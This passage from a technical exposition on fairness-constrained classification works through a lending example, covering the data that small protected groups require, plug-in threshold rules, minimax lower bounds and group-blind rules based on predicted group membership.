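The smaller count dominates this formula. In a sample of 1,000 people with a 60% acceptance rate, the standard error is 0.16 if group 0 has only 10 members, compared with about 0.05 if it has 100, as in the running example. With 10 members, the group's measured acceptance rate can also change only in steps of ten percentage points.

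The lender needs about 27,000 people to bring the standard error down to 0.01 if group 0's share is 10%, and about 240,000 if it is 1%. Both samples contain roughly 2,500 members of group 0. The standard error depends mainly on how many people from the small group the lender observes, and the group's share determines how many others it must sample to find them. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (2026) accordingly proposes the minimum number of samples from each group as the natural measure of how much data an audit of demographic parity needs.

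When the lender refits the multiplier, error in the measured gap shifts the thresholds, and nearly all of the shift falls on the small group. In this example, group 0's threshold moves by 0.8p_1 times the error and group 1's by 0.8p_0 times. With 10 people from group 0 among 1,000, a typical error of 16 percentage points moves group 0's threshold by about 0.12 and group 1's by about 0.001. Averaged over many samples, these shifts add only about two classification errors per 10,000 applicants, and the damage is almost entirely to parity.

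Equal opportunity reduces the count further because it compares only repayers. If group 0 makes up 10% of applicants, a sample of 1,000 labeled applicants includes about 40 repayers from group 0. The standard error of the gap is then about 0.07, and reducing it to 0.01 would require about 48,000 labeled applicants. If group 0 makes up 1%, a sample of 1,000 includes four of its repayers on average, and about one sample in fifty includes none.

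### Dividing by a small share

The threshold for group 0 is 1/2 − λ/(2p_0). The shift λ/(2p_0) stays bounded as the group's share p_0 shrinks, because the multiplier λ shrinks with it. Under exact parity in this example, the two thresholds must differ by 0.2, so λ = 0.4p_1p_0. Group 0's threshold therefore moves by 0.2p_1, which is at most 0.2, and group 1's moves by 0.2p_0.

| Share of group 0 | λ | Threshold, group 1 | Threshold, group 0 | Extra errors per 10,000 | People needed for a standard error of 0.01 |
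|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1000 | 0.600 | 0.400 | 125 | 10,000 |
| 10% | 0.0360 | 0.520 | 0.320 | 45 | 27,000 |
| 1% | 0.0040 | 0.502 | 0.302 | 5 | 240,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.0004 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.5 | 2.3 million |

As the protected group gets smaller, the rule stabilizes, but checking it requires more data. The total accuracy lost to parity also falls, from 125 errors per 10,000 when the groups are equal in size to five per 10,000 when the protected group is 1% of the population.

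Under demographic parity, the range that Zeng and colleagues use for λ keeps both thresholds between 0 and 1 in every population. Under equal opportunity, when group 0 is the disadvantaged group, its threshold is 1/(2 + λ/p_{1,0}). This formula keeps the threshold between 0 and one half however large λ/p_{1,0} becomes. In the running example, the threshold approaches 0.374 as the group's share goes to zero.

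Members of the small group receive nearly all of the adjustment. With equal shares, both thresholds move by 0.1. When group 0's share is 1%, its threshold moves by 0.198 and group 1's by 0.002. Here the small group gets more loans as a result. If it had the higher acceptance rate, its members would lose loans instead, and the constraint would barely affect the large group.

Dividing by the estimated share can produce a large gap when the lender keeps λ fixed. The relative error of an estimated share is roughly 1/√n_0, so it is large for a small group even when the absolute error is tiny. Suppose group 0's share is 1% and a sample of 1,000 includes seven of its members instead of the expected ten, a shortfall of about one standard deviation. With λ fixed at its correct value, the lender computes a threshold of 0.217 for group 0 instead of 0.302. It then accepts 73% of the group, and the gap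 is almost 11 points in group 0's favor. If the lender knew the acceptance rates exactly, refitting λ would close this gap, as it did at a 10% share.

### What the theorems show and hide

Many theorems state a rate in the total sample size n and absorb group size into a constant. For their explicit rates under equal opportunity, Hou and Zhang assume that p_{1,1} and p_{1,0} both exceed some fixed positive number. That number doesn't appear in the excess risk bound, only as a divisor in a side condition. The assumption is reasonable for a lender whose group shares stay the same as its records accumulate. But the resulting bound doesn't show how much harder a 1% group is than a 10% group, although the safety margin in the same paper does depend on the number of repayers in each group. The regret bound of Khurana and colleagues includes the share explicitly, as a factor of 1/p_{1,0}.

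The multi-class plug-in theorem of Zhang and colleagues comes in both forms. Their classifier is group-blind and slightly randomized, with a parameter τ that controls the amount of randomness. The main text bounds the violation by the error in the estimated probabilities, the sampling error divided by τ, and the error in the estimated constraint coefficients, up to a constant. Group size is nowhere to be seen. The full theorem in the appendix reveals it. Write p_min for the smallest group share, G for the number of groups, N for the sample size, and r for the largest coefficient in the constraint divided by p_min. With probability at least 1 − ξ, the violation is at most the sum of four terms:

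- r times the total average error of the estimated class probabilities (counted G times) and group probabilities
- 2G/p_min times the largest error in the constraint coefficients, which the lender computes from estimated shares
- a sampling term proportional to r²/(τ√N) when one constraint dominates
- √( (9 + 4r²/p_min²) log(8G/ξ) / N )

The first term includes the factor r because the bound averages probability errors over the whole population. If the errors are confined to a group that makes up 10% of people, this average is ten times smaller than the average error within the group. Dividing by the group's share corrects for this.

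The last term is far too large for small groups. Zhang and colleagues compare each group's rate with the overall rate, so in the running example the largest coefficient is 0.9 and r is 9. At 95% confidence the term is then about 430/√N. Reducing it to 0.05 takes about 75 million records, or about 900 billion at a 1% share. For a single rule fixed in advance, the standard-error formula gives roughly 4,000 records in the running example and 36,000 at a 1% share. The theorem covers a harder problem, since it holds for every multiplier at once and for group-blind rules with any number of classes, but a tenfold smaller share still should not require ten thousand times as much data.

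The theorem also requires at least (8/p_min) log(16KG/ξ) records, where K is the number of constraints, to ensure that no estimated share is less than half the true one. This minimum is about 630 records when p_min is 10% and 6,300 when it is 1%. It grows in proportion to 1/p_min, like the result of the direct calculation.

The same theorem's bound on lost accuracy grows as the smallest share shrinks, the opposite of what happens in the running example. The bound multiplies r by a fixed upper limit on the multipliers. For a group-aware lender under demographic parity, the multiplier is at most the smaller share, so the product of r and the multiplier would stay bounded. The multiplier has no such limit for group-blind rules, so this looseness in the bound may be harder to remove for them.

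A simpler bound makes it easier to see where the exaggeration comes from. Zamani, Sadeghi and Skoglund (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Adaptive Learning Under Privacy and Fairness Constraints*, prove that the measured and true demographic parity gaps differ on average by at most

(1/p_0 + 1/p_1) √( (κ + log 2)/(2n) )

Here κ is an upper limit on the mutual information between the trained model and the groups and features in its training data, which measures how closely the model depends on that particular sample. This information is zero for a rule fixed in advance and grows when a lender keeps adjusting a model on the same records. With κ = 0 and a protected group that makes up 10% of 1,000 people, the bound is 0.21. Reducing the bound to 0.01 would take about 430,000 people, while a standard error of 0.01 would take 27,000.

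Zamani and colleagues remark that the dependence on group size is not an artifact of their method, because a group's average weights each member by 1/p_0, where p_0 is the group's share, and this gives rare groups a larger range and variance. Small groups do need more data, but the range and variance grow at different rates. The weighted decision lies between 0 and 1/p_0, and the proof uses only this range, so its required sample size grows like 1/p_0². Because the weighted decision is zero for everyone outside the group, its variance grows only like 1/p_0. For a rule fixed in advance, the required sample size therefore needs to grow only like 1/p_0.

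*A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (2024) gives a bound with the same structure, in which one over the group's probability multiplies a term of order 1/√N. By contrast, Charpentier and colleagues derive high-probability bounds for fair regression that depend on √(log(1/ξ)/N_a), where N_a is the number of calibration records from group a. Because these bounds use the group's own count, they have the correct dependence on group size.

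### Many groups and overlapping groups

Small groups are unavoidable when a lender has to consider several protected attributes together. Yang, Cisse and Koyejo (2020), in *Fairness with Overlapping Groups*, distinguish three ways of forming groups from M yes-or-no attributes. Taking each attribute separately gives 2M overlapping groups, such as women, men, older people and younger people. Taking every full combination gives 2^M groups that do not overlap. Allowing any attribute to be left open gives 3^M groups, which include all the groups from the other two methods. With ten attributes, the three counts are 20, 1,024 and 59,049.

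Suppose a lender has 10,000 applicants and records three independent attributes, each with a 10% minority. Each minority has about 1,000 members, so the standard error of its gap is 1.6 points. About ten people are in all three minorities, and the standard error of their gap is 16 points. Checking many gaps at once also requires a wider margin, but this effect is minor. With a standard correction, going from two groups to 1,024 widens the margin by a factor of 1.6 if the groups stay the same size. Splitting the same population into 1,024 equal groups instead of two widens it by a further factor of 23.

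A lender can't avoid the problem by checking only the large groups. Suppose two independent attributes each divide applicants in half. A lender that approves everybody with both attributes or neither, and refuses everybody else, accepts exactly half of each single-attribute group, but approval rates differ by 100 percentage points between some combinations of attributes. Yang and colleagues prove that, under weak conditions, fairness across all combinations implies fairness across the overlapping groups, and that the converse does not hold.

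Constraining single attributes still has a practical advantage, because it lets the lender set a threshold for a combination of attributes that is missing from its calibration sample. The optimal rule adds one correction for each protected group an applicant belongs to, with that group's share as a divisor, and the lender can learn these corrections from groups much larger than the combination. It still needs to estimate the applicant's class probability, and for a rare combination that estimate has to come from people who differ from the applicant in some respect.

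The asymmetry from the start of this section also appears in two of the paper's theorems. For a method that trains under the constraint, the excess error depends on the total sample size, and the violation depends on the smallest group's sample size. For the plug-in method, the same bound applies to both. It contains the smallest group's sample size, the average probability error multiplied by the sum of 1/π_g over the groups, and a term of order 1/√n multiplied by the sum of 1/π_g², where π_g is the share of group g.

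The inverse square comes from the error in the estimated shares, and it is again much larger than necessary. An error in π_g changes 1/π_g by about that error divided by π_g². But the sampling error of a small share is small, of order √(π_g/n), and the wrong correction affects only the people in the group. Together, these make the average effect of order 1/√(nπ_g). For a 10% group and 1,000 records, that is 0.1, whereas 1/(π_g²√n) is 3.2. Yang and colleagues expect that a finer analysis could improve their bounds. They consider some dependence on the smallest group unavoidable, since a lender has to estimate a group's violation to control it, and the standard-error calculation supports this view.

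For the largest collection of groups, they adopt a remedy that Kearns and colleagues proposed in 2018, which multiplies each group's violation by its share. Empty groups then drop out, and the sampling error of a small group's weighted violation becomes negligible. But the same weighting that makes the constraint easy to estimate also makes it, like the error rate, insensitive to how small groups are treated, so it gives them almost no protection. The lender that refuses the entire 1% group has an acceptance rate for that group 62 points below the overall rate, but the weighted violation is only 0.006, which would pass a limit of 0.01.

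### What a lender can do about a small group

One remedy is to pool data, so that records from the large group help to estimate the small group's class probabilities. Suppose that in one credit grade 40% of group 0 and 45% of group 1 repay, and the lender has ten records from group 0 and 90 from group 1. Using group 0's records alone gives an estimate with a standard error of 0.155. Pooling all 100 gives an estimate that is 0.045 too high on average, but it varies much less, so its root-mean-square error is only 0.067. With 1,000 and 9,000 records, pooling is worse, because the bias is still 0.045 while the separate estimate has a standard error of only 0.015. At the same ratio of group sizes, the two methods are equally accurate when the lender has about 106 records from group 0 in that grade.

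Pooling improves only the probability estimates. The calibration step still needs people from the small group, because records from group 1 cannot be used to estimate what share of group 0 a given rule approves. Pooling also tends to make errors systematic. In this grade it overstates group 0's chance of repaying, and under equal opportunity an unlabeled calibration sample would not correct that error.

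Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025), in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, analyze a planner who must fit one linear regression to two groups whose true coefficients differ, and who chooses how much weight each group's squared error gets. They note that the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act is commonly interpreted to prohibit separate lending models for different groups. Estimation from a finite sample always raises the weighted error, but the effect can be very uneven, with one group's error rising while the other's falls. The fitted model can therefore miss the planner's intended balance even when the weighted error rises only slightly. These results concern regression, with fairness defined as similar prediction errors, so they apply to threshold rules only by analogy. The same mechanisms appear in an extension to logistic regression and related models.

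Collecting more data from the small group addresses the problem more directly. For a standard error of 0.01 at a 60% acceptance rate, the lender needs 4,800 people from each group, or 9,600 in total, whatever the group shares are. A random sample would need 27,000 people if the small group's share is 10%, and about 240,000 if it is 1%. Under demographic parity, the extra data can be inexpensive because the calibration sample needs no repayment records, so the lender can use all its past applicants from group 0. The balanced sample doesn't reflect the true group shares, so the lender must take them from its full records. Under equal opportunity, the extra data is more expensive because each additional label requires a loan.

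Even a lender that cared only about accuracy should oversample the small group when it fits a separate model for each group, because an additional record improves accuracy more where records are few. Under the smoothness assumptions used above, with a margin exponent of 1, the best number of training records for a group is proportional to its share of the population raised to the power 3/5. A group with 10% of the population should then supply about 21% of the records.

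Fallah and colleagues derive a comparable rule for their shared model. If the planner already knows how the features vary within each group, it should take more observations from groups with more weight in its objective, noisier outcomes or more variable features. Having to learn this variation from the same sample adds a bias that grows with the difference between the groups' coefficients. When the groups are very different, the best design moves toward equal sample sizes, even if the planner gives one group more weight. A lender therefore has the most reason to collect balanced data when its groups differ most, which is also when pooling works worst.

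Oversampling has limits. Copying records, or giving them more weight, changes the training objective but adds no information about the group. If only 50 people from group 0 apply in a year, the standard error of their acceptance rate is about seven percentage points under any sampling plan.

The remaining option is to allow a wider gap. A lender with 100 people from group 0 among 1,000 who aims for a measured gap of zero can be about 95% sure that the true gap is within ten points. It could reasonably commit to δ = 0.10 but not to δ = 0.05. With only ten people from group 0, the same calculation gives 31 points, which is more than the 25-point gap of the unconstrained rule, so the lender cannot credibly promise a smaller gap than it would get by ignoring the constraint. Allowing a wider gap gains little accuracy, because closing the whole gap for a 1% group adds only five errors per 10,000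 applicants. The lender can therefore still aim for parity in its decisions and publish the wider figure as the tightest limit it can verify.

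## How much of the loss is unavoidable?

The earlier bounds on lost accuracy are upper limits on what a lender loses if it follows a particular method. They leave open whether another method would lose much less. Statisticians approach that question with a minimax lower bound, which for fairness-aware excess risk has the form

inf_f̂ sup_P E[d_E(f̂)] ≥ c n^(−r)

Here n is the number of labeled records, P ranges over a class of populations, f̂ ranges over all methods of turning n records into a classifier, and c is a positive constant. For every method, the worst-case average loss over these populations is at least c n^(−r). If some method has an upper bound on this loss with the same exponent r, then n^(−r) is the minimax rate, and other methods can improve only the constant.

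Such a bound describes the worst population, which can change with the sample size. A particular lender's applicants may be much easier to classify, so it may lose less. The bound also depends on what the lender knows about its class probabilities. If it knows that they follow a logistic regression with a fixed number of features, its estimation error shrinks like 1/√n, which is faster than any rate available to a lender that knows only that they vary smoothly.

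### Smoothness and dimension

The dimension d is the number of features, and the smoothness β limits how abruptly the class probability can change as the features change. When β = 1, the class probabilities of two applicants in the same group differ by at most a constant times the distance between their features. When β = 2, the class probability has a slope everywhere, and a straight-line approximation around any applicant is wrong by at most a constant times the squared distance from that applicant. For general β, the approximation is a polynomial whose degree is the largest integer below β, and its error is at most a constant times the distance raised to the power β.

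To estimate the class probability for one applicant, a lender can average the outcomes of past borrowers with similar features. If it uses borrowers within a distance h, it finds about n h^d of them, so the noise in the average is of order 1/√(n h^d). Because these borrowers differ from the applicant, the estimate also has a bias, which is of order h^β if the lender fits a polynomial to the outcomes instead of only averaging them. The two errors balance when h = n^(−1/(2β+d)), which makes the total error of order n^(−β/(2β+d)).

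With 10,000 records, two features and β = 1, this gives h = 0.1, about 100 similar borrowers and an error of order 0.1. With four features, h must increase to 0.22 to include even 22 borrowers, and the error is of order 0.22.

### The two terms of the lower bound

Zeng and colleagues prove a lower bound for group-aware classifiers under demographic parity. When the constraint binds and the gap changes continuously with λ, the worst-case fairness-aware excess risk of any method is at least a constant times

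n^(−(γ+1)β/(2β+d)) + n^(−(γ+1)/(2γ))

The first term comes from estimating the class probabilities. Audibert and Tsybakov found the same rate for classification without a fairness constraint. The second term comes from estimating the thresholds. It is absent when there is no constraint or the constraint is slack, because the lender then knows that the threshold is one half.

FairBayes-DDP+, the plug-in method with offsets for tied applicants, attains this rate. Its upper bound has the form (ε_η + n^(−1/(2γ)))^(1+γ), and substituting n^(−β/(2β+d)) for ε_η gives the two terms above. So no method can improve on the plug-in approach's fairness-aware excess risk by more than a constant factor over this class of populations.

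### Why the probabilities cost something

The proof for the first term uses Assouad's lemma, which breaks one estimation problem into many yes-or-no guesses and adds up the wrong ones. The proof divides part of the feature space into small cells of width h. In each cell, a bump moves the class probability slightly above or slightly below the group's fair threshold, and the direction in one cell gives no information about the others.

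Suppose a lender has 10,000 records from a group whose threshold is near one half, with 100 records in each cell. If the repayment probability in a cell is either 0.02 above or 0.02 below the threshold, the lender has to tell apart two probabilities that differ by 0.04, using an average with a standard error of 0.05. Its best guess is wrong about a third of the time. Each wrong guess gives everyone in the cell the wrong decision, which adds 0.04 per person to the excess risk.

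The exponent follows from making the bumps as large as possible while keeping them hard to detect. Smoothness allows a bump of height h^β, up to a constant. The lender cannot reliably tell its direction if that height is no larger than the noise 1/√(n h^d), which again gives h = n^(−1/(2β+d)). The margin condition limits the share of people in all these cells to order h^(βγ), since their class probabilities are so close to the threshold. The lender is wrong about a fixed fraction of these people, at a cost of order h^β each, so its loss is of order

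h^(βγ) × h^β = n^(−(γ+1)β/(2β+d))

If applicants are spread fairly evenly over the feature space, each cell contains a share h^d of them, so the construction has about h^(βγ−d) cells. For small h, it has room for at least one cell only if βγ ≤ d. Hou and Zhang impose this condition in their own lower bound and call it standard in this kind of analysis.

### Why the thresholds cost something

The proof of the second term needs only two populations. It uses Le Cam's method, which starts with two populations that produce nearly the same data but require different decisions. Zeng and colleagues choose a pair in which each combination of features has the same class probabilities in both populations. Only the share of people with each combination differs, and this is enough to change the fair thresholds.

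Population A is the running example with exact parity. Population B is the same, except that 5% of group 0 have features associated with a class probability above 0.6 instead of below 0.2.

| | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|
| Group 0 with class probability below 0.2 | 25% | 20% |
| Group 0 with class probability above 0.6 | 25% | 30% |
| Fair threshold, group 1 | 0.520 | 0.516 |
| Fair threshold, group 0 | 0.320 | 0.356 |

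Scores near both thresholds are unchanged in B, but group 0's acceptance rate is five points higher at any threshold between 0.2 and 0.6, so the lender needs a smaller correction to reach parity.

Suppose the lender knows every class probability and has a sample of 1,000 applicants, about 100 of them from group 0. About 25 of those 100 would have a class probability above 0.6 in population A, and about 30 would in population B. Either count varies by four or five from sample to sample, so even with the best possible test, the lender would pick the wrong population about a quarter of the time.

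A lender that uses A's thresholds in population B has a fairness-aware excess risk of 1.8 errors per 10,000 applicants. If it instead uses thresholds halfway between the two pairs, the excess risk is 0.45 errors per 10,000 in either population, and the gap between the groups is 2.5 points, favoring group 1 in A and group 0 in B. As with small groups, nearly all of the damage is to parity.

With 4,000 applicants, a population that differs from A by 2.5% of group 0 would be equally hard to tell apart from A. The thresholds would be half as far apart, and the loss from compromising would be a quarter as large. This matches the second term, which is 1/n when γ = 1.

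For other margin exponents, the two populations again differ in their acceptance rates by about 1/√n, the largest difference that can go undetected in n records. As in the upper bound, a difference of this size moves the threshold by an amount of order n^(−1/(2γ)). Using the wrong threshold changes the decision for a share of people of order 1/√n, with a loss of order n^(−1/(2γ)) for each of them, so the overall loss is of order n^(−(γ+1)/(2γ)).

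One condition in the paper appears to contain a misprint. The data can determine the thresholds only if enough people are near them, so Zeng and colleagues require the share of people within a distance t of a threshold to be at least a multiple of t^(1/γ). But their margin condition caps that share at a multiple of t^γ. When γ is above 1, no population can satisfy both conditions, because t^γ is much smaller than t^(1/γ) for small t. The two-population construction in their proof uses t^γ, and that exponent gives the rate they state. As of June 2025, they had posted only the original version, from March 2024.

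The lower bound assumes that the lender has only n labeled records. The two populations differ only in their features, not in who repays, so unlabeled applicants are as useful as labeled ones for telling them apart. With N additional unlabeled applicants, the same argument gives a threshold term with n + N in place of n. A lender with few repayment records but millions of applications can therefore make this term negligible, while the first term does not change.

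### Which term is larger

The term with the smaller exponent shrinks more slowly and eventually dominates. The threshold term dominates when (γ+1)/(2γ) is less than (γ+1)β/(2β+d), which simplifies to

γ > 1 + d/(2β)

For β = 1, d = 4 and γ = 4, the right-hand side is 3, so the threshold term dominates. The exponents are 0.83 for the probability term and 0.625 for the threshold term. With 10,000 records, the two terms are about 0.0005 and 0.003, ignoring constants. For β = 1, d = 2 and γ = 1, the exponents are 0.5 and 1, so the probability term dominates.

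The second case is probably much more common. If β is at least 1 and the class probability crosses the threshold somewhere in a well-populated part of the feature space, the share of people whose class probability is within t of the threshold is at least proportional to t, so γ cannot exceed 1. With four features, γ could equal 4 if the class probability touched the threshold at a single point and moved away from it in every direction, since the number of people within a distance r of a point is proportional to r⁴. It could also equal 4 if there were very few applicants where the crossing would occur. Neither is likely for a lender with a broad range of applicants.

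The condition βγ ≤ d narrows the range further, because combined with γ > 1 + d/(2β) it requires d > 2β. With two features and β = 1, for example, the threshold term would require γ > 2, but the condition caps γ at 2.

These comparisons apply to large samples. At a realistic sample size, the constants could make the threshold term the larger one, especially if the lender has a good model of repayment and very few applicants from one group.

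### When compliance is compulsory

The infimum in the bound of Zeng and colleagues covers every classifier, including those that break the constraint. Hou and Zhang count only algorithms that keep the true gap within δ with probability at least 1 − ξ, and these algorithms must do so for every population in the class. For group-aware rules under equal opportunity, they prove that any such algorithm has, for some population, an ordinary excess risk of at least a constant times

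N^(−β(1+γ)/(2β+d))

where N is now the total number of records, for training and calibration together. The excess risk reaches this level with probability at least c − ξ, for a constant c between 0 and 1 that the theorem does not specify. A lender that accepts a 5% chance of violation learns something from this only if c is above 0.05.

The standard arguments for proving lower bounds, Le Cam's and Assouad's, do not work for this problem. They rely on a classifier close to the best one for population A being far from the best one for population B, so that its two losses add up to at least some positive amount. Under a fairness constraint, a classifier that violates the constraint in both populations can have negative excess risk in both, so the sum has no positive lower bound. Zeng and colleagues avoided this by using a measure that is never negative. Hou and Zhang kept the ordinary measure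 and developed a new proof technique.

Their lower bound contains only the probability term, while their upper bound also contains the cost of the safety margin, |λ|/√n, where n is the size of the calibration sample. If the training and calibration samples are of similar size, the two bounds match up to logarithmic factors when the safety margin's cost shrinks at least as fast as the probability term. This happens when

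2βγ ≤ d

With β = 1 and γ = 1, two features are enough. With β = 2 and γ = 1, the lender needs at least four. With fewer features, the upper bound shrinks like 1/√n and the lower bound shrinks faster, so the theorem does not determine whether a compliant lender can avoid the loss from the margin.

A variant of the two-population argument suggests that it does. Suppose the constraint is demographic parity with δ = 0.05, and population C is the same as population A except that 5% of group 0 have moved the other way, from class probabilities above 0.6 to below 0.2. At any threshold between 0.2 and 0.6, the gap is five points larger in C than in A. A rule that just meets the constraint in C therefore has a gap of zero in A, where the lender was allowed a gap of five points.

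The lender cannot reliably tell A from C with a sample of 1,000 applicants. If it complies in 95% of samples from C, then in at least 40% of samples from A it must also choose a rule that would comply in C. In A, such a rule makes about 16 more errors per 10,000 applicants than the fair optimal rule. As the sample grows, the largest difference the lender can miss shrinks like 1/√n, but each unit of unused gap still adds about λ to the risk. A loss of order |λ|/√n therefore seems unavoidable for group-aware lenders whenever the constraint clearly binds, which would make the upper bound the true rate. For group-blind rules, Hou and Zhang prove a lower bound that includes a term of this kind.

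The allowed gap, δ, also has to be large enough relative to the sampling error. Hou and Zhang point out that if δ is of smaller order, any algorithm with their guarantee has an excess risk that does not shrink to zero for some populations. In the extreme case of δ = 0, a lender can guarantee exactly equal acceptance rates in 95% of samples, whatever the population, only by ignoring the features and approving everyone, nobody or a random selection. In the running example, approving everyone gives an error rate of 42%, compared with 29.2% for the fair optimal rule. A lender that accepts a small violation avoids this problem, and Zeng and colleagues' theory covers exact parity.

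### Two standards for the same lender

The two papers reach different rates largely because they treat a small violation differently. Ordinary excess risk also includes λ times the unused part of the allowed gap. This term averages about zero for a lender that aims exactly at δ, but not for one that leaves a safety margin.

The table shows how large the difference is for the earlier lender, with δ = 0.05 and 10,000 calibration applicants. In this example, the lender knows every class probability and aims for a measured gap of either 0.05 or the safer 0.023.

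| | Aims for 0.05 | Aims for 0.023 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of breaking the constraint | about 50% | about 5% |
| Average fairness-aware excess risk, errors per 10,000 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Average ordinary excess risk, errors per 10,000 | 0.2 | 8.5 |

The lender that breaks the constraint half the time scores better on both measures, and only Hou and Zhang's compliance requirement rules it out. With a hundred times as much calibration data, the cautious lender's ordinary excess risk falls about tenfold, to 0.8 errors per 10,000. The fairness-aware excess risk falls a hundredfold for both lenders.

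The next table compares the exponents of the three sources of loss. A smaller exponent means the loss declines more slowly. The first two columns of exponents determine the rate for fairness-aware excess risk, and the first and third determine the upper bound for a lender that must comply.

| β | d | γ | Estimating probabilities | Estimating thresholds | Safety margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
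| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 0.17 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.50 |

Since (γ+1)/(2γ) is always greater than one half, the threshold term shrinks faster than the loss from the safety margin, so it never affects a compliant lender's rate. With ten features, the probability term is the largest under either standard, and halving it takes 64 times as much data. The choice of standard then hardly affects the rate, and the lender would gain most from a better model of repayment.

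### How the simulation compares with the rates

In the simulation of FairBayes-DDP+ described earlier, fairness-aware excess risk fell faster than 1/√n and the average gap fell more slowly. The simulation used β = 1, d = 2 and γ = 1. With these values, the lower bound has exponents of 0.5 and 1, so 1/√n is also the minimax rate for fairness-aware excess risk. The table columns marked "at 1/√n" apply that rate starting from the result for 100 records.

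| Training records | Fairness-aware excess risk | At 1/√n | Average gap | At 1/√n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.041 | 0.041 | 0.066 | 0.066 |
| 800 | 0.010 | 0.014 | 0.027 | 0.023 |
| 12,800 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.006 |

In the simulation, the fairness-aware excess risk fell with an exponent of about 0.62 over the whole range, or between 0.58 and 0.68 allowing for rounding in the published figures. This is faster than the minimax rate, but the simulation uses a single population and the lower bound concerns the worst one in the class, so the result neither contradicts nor confirms the bound. It does show that the method performs at least as well as the guarantee in an ordinary case.

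The average gap fell with an exponent of only about 0.39, and the decline slowed from 0.43 between 100 and 800 records to 0.36 after that. One possible cause is that the gap was measured as an average of absolute gaps, which includes noise from the test sample. That noise stays the same however much training data the lender has.

Zeng and colleagues write that they used 1,000 test points, but this does not fit their results. With 500 people in each group and acceptance rates near one half, the measured gap has a standard error of 0.032. Even a classifier with no true gap would show an average absolute gap of about 0.025, but the reported average is 0.010. Similarly, the standard deviation of 0.013 reported for δ = 0.10 is less than half of what the test sample alone would produce. The description of the training samples doesn't fit the results either, since it stops at 3,200 records and the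 results continue to 12,800.

The test set was therefore probably larger than stated, unless the gap was calculated from the known distribution. A test set of 10,000 would add noise of about 0.008 to the average absolute gap. Removing that noise would leave an underlying gap of about 0.006 at 12,800 training records, almost exactly what the 1/√n rate predicts. This test-set size is a conjecture, and the offsets in FairBayes-DDP+ could also explain a slower decline. The fairness-aware excess risk depends less on test-set size, because it involves no absolute value and its test noise largely cancels over 1,000 repetitions.

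## What if group membership must be predicted?

A lender cannot apply different thresholds to groups 1 and 0 if it cannot use group membership when it makes a decision. A law or contract may forbid using group membership, or the lender may never have asked applicants for it. Sometimes the organization making the decision has only a score from an outside supplier. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) studies this situation in education, where vendors control the early warning systems that predict which students will succeed. In all these cases, the decision-maker can still use other features to estimate how likely each person is to belong to each group.

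### The group-blind rule

Let ρ_1(x) be the probability that someone with features x is in group 1, and ρ_0(x) = 1 − ρ_1(x) the probability that they are in group 0. The class probability η(x) is now the chance of repaying given the features alone. Under demographic parity, the gap of a group-blind classifier f is

E[ρ_1(X) f(X)]/p_1 − E[ρ_0(X) f(X)]/p_0 = E[φ(X) f(X)]

where

φ(x) = ρ_1(x)/p_1 − ρ_0(x)/p_0 = (ρ_1(x) − p_1)/(p_1 p_0)

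The function φ is the earlier weight w, averaged over the groups the applicant might belong to. The Lagrange argument then works as before. The fair optimal rule approves when

2η(x) − 1 > λφ(x)

An applicant who is more likely than average to be in group 1 has a positive φ and a threshold above one half. If the applicant is as likely as average to be in group 1, φ is zero and the threshold is one half. An applicant's threshold is the average of the two group thresholds for the same λ, weighted by the applicant's probability of being in each group. In the running example with λ = 0.036, someone who is 60% likely to be in group 1 has a threshold of 0.6 × 0.52 + 0.4 × 0.32 = 0.44.

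For equal opportunity, let ρ_{a|1}(x) be the probability that a repayer with features x is in group a. An approved applicant is then a repayer from group a with probability η(x)ρ_{a|1}(x), so

φ(x) = η(x) [ ρ_{1|1}(x)/p_{1,1} − ρ_{0|1}(x)/p_{1,0} ]

In the running example, p_{1,1} = 0.54 and p_{1,0} = 0.04, so about 93% of repayers are in group 1. Suppose an applicant has class probability 0.4 and, if they repay, is 90% likely to be in group 1. Their φ is 0.4 × (0.9/0.54 − 0.1/0.04) = −0.33, and their threshold is below one half. Hou and Zhang interpret the sign of φ as the best guess of the applicant's group when errors in the two groups count equally, and its size as the confidence in that guess.

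### What the lender loses even with perfect estimates

Suppose the lender in the running example has one score for each applicant, equal to the true class probability, and group membership adds no information about repayment once the score is known. Everyone with a score below 0.2 is in group 0, and everyone above 0.8 is in group 1. Between those values, 90% of applicants are in group 1, the same as in the whole population, so φ is zero there under demographic parity.

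The group-aware lender closed the gap mainly by approving people in group 0 with scores between 0.32 and 0.50. The group-blind lender cannot do this, because approving everyone in that range raises both groups' acceptance rates equally. Its most accurate option is to approve applicants with scores below 0.2, who all belong to group 0. To reach parity, it has to approve all of them while refusing everyone between 0.2 and 0.5.

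| | Group-aware | Group-blind, score only |
|---|---|---|
| λ at δ = 0.05 | 0.0288 | 0.092 |
| Extra errors per 10,000 at δ = 0.05 | 29 | 152 |
| λ at δ = 0 | 0.036 | 0.100 |
| Extra errors per 10,000 at δ = 0 | 45 | 200 |

When the lender must predict group membership, even the first small reduction in the gap adds errors, at a rate of 0.06 per unit of gap. For the group-aware lender, that rate starts at zero. Exact equal opportunity adds about 530 errors per 10,000, compared with 18 for the group-aware lender.

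This rule would be hard to defend, since it refuses an applicant in group 0 with a score of 0.4 and approves one with a score of 0.1. Other features can make the result less extreme. If the group-blind lender could infer an applicant's group exactly from address and occupation, it could use the group-aware rule and make only 45 extra errors. It would then be treating the groups differently without observing group membership, so good group predictions may defeat the purpose of a ban on using that information.

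### When the group prediction is wrong

A group-blind lender has to estimate whether each applicant's threshold should rise or fall, which a group-aware lender knows. Suppose an applicant in the running example is 95% likely to be in group 1, but the lender estimates 85%. The true φ is 0.56, and the estimate is −0.56. With λ = 0.092, the lender uses a threshold of 0.474 when it should be 0.526.

Such errors also complicate refitting. When λ rises, the lender approves more people with negative estimates of φ and refuses more people with positive ones. If the signs are right, each of these decisions shrinks the gap. But if 2% of applicants have the error just described, approving them all widens the gap by 1.1 percentage points. The gap may therefore fall, rise and fall again as λ grows.

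A bisection search, which repeatedly halves the interval that should contain λ, can then miss the smallest suitable value. Hou and Zhang suggest trying a grid of values instead, although they report that bisection worked well in their own experiments.

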